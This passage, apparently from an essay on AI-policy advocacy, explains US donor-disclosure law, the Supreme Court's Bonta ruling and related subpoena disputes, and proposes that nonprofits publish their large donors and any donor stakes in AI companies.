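O'Leary and Smith both wanted to know who pays for advocacy, a reasonable question for the public to ask. US law requires only partial disclosure. A public charity generally has to tell the IRS who gave it $5,000 or more in a year, on a form called Schedule B, but can remove the names from the public copy. A 501(c)(4) reports the amounts of the large gifts it receives, but not the donors' names. If it pays for advertisements supporting or opposing federal candidates, it may also have to name donors who gave for that purpose.

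States have limited power to demand more. California used to require charities that raised money there to send the state their Schedule B. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement by six votes to three. The majority reasoned as follows:

1. People who fear exposure may stop supporting a cause, so forced disclosure of donors can restrict the freedom of association that the First Amendment protects.
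2. A state therefore needs an important reason for requiring disclosure, and must tailor the requirement narrowly to that reason.
3. Preventing fraud by charities is an important reason.
4. But California collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It could have asked for the names when it had grounds to suspect a particular charity.

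California had also promised to keep the forms confidential but accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website. The three dissenting justices objected that the majority had struck down the rule for every charity without evidence that most donors faced any threat. Many donors are happy for people to know about their gifts.

Smith argued in his subpoena letters that *Bonta* did not protect the three organisations because it concerned disclosure "untethered to any legitimate governmental interest". That misdescribes the case, since the Court accepted California's interest and objected to how the state pursued it. A better argument would be that Smith's committee asked three named organisations about particular payments, which is much closer to the targeted approach the Court recommended.

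A federal appeals court held in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) that the First Amendment can also protect a campaign's internal communications from the other side in a lawsuit. The side seeking them must show that they are highly relevant and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. OpenAI's demand for every funder's name looks weaker by that standard, because OpenAI could have asked Musk whom he funded.

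The case for disclosure is strongest for large donors with money at stake. Suppose a charity sends a state senator a study in favour of licensing AI developers, and its biggest donor owns $500 million of shares in a lab that would easily get a licence. The study may still be right, but the senator would want a second opinion. A lab engineer who gives the same charity $200 has no such influence, and disclosure could harm their career.

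A nonprofit can respect both concerns by publishing the names of donors who provide more than, say, 5% of its budget. For a group that spends $2 million a year, that means gifts above $100,000. A group as small as the Midas Project would also need a dollar minimum, because 5% of its income is less than $3,750. Saying which of the named donors hold large stakes in AI companies would also help.

Voluntary disclosure works poorly for groups with something to hide. Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation, would gain little by naming its donors. Even honest disclosure can fail to reveal the real source of the money, because a gift through a donor-advised fund may appear under the name of the charity that runs the fund. Singham's payments went through such a fund at Goldman Sachs, which closed it in early 2024 after journalists wrote about the arrangement.
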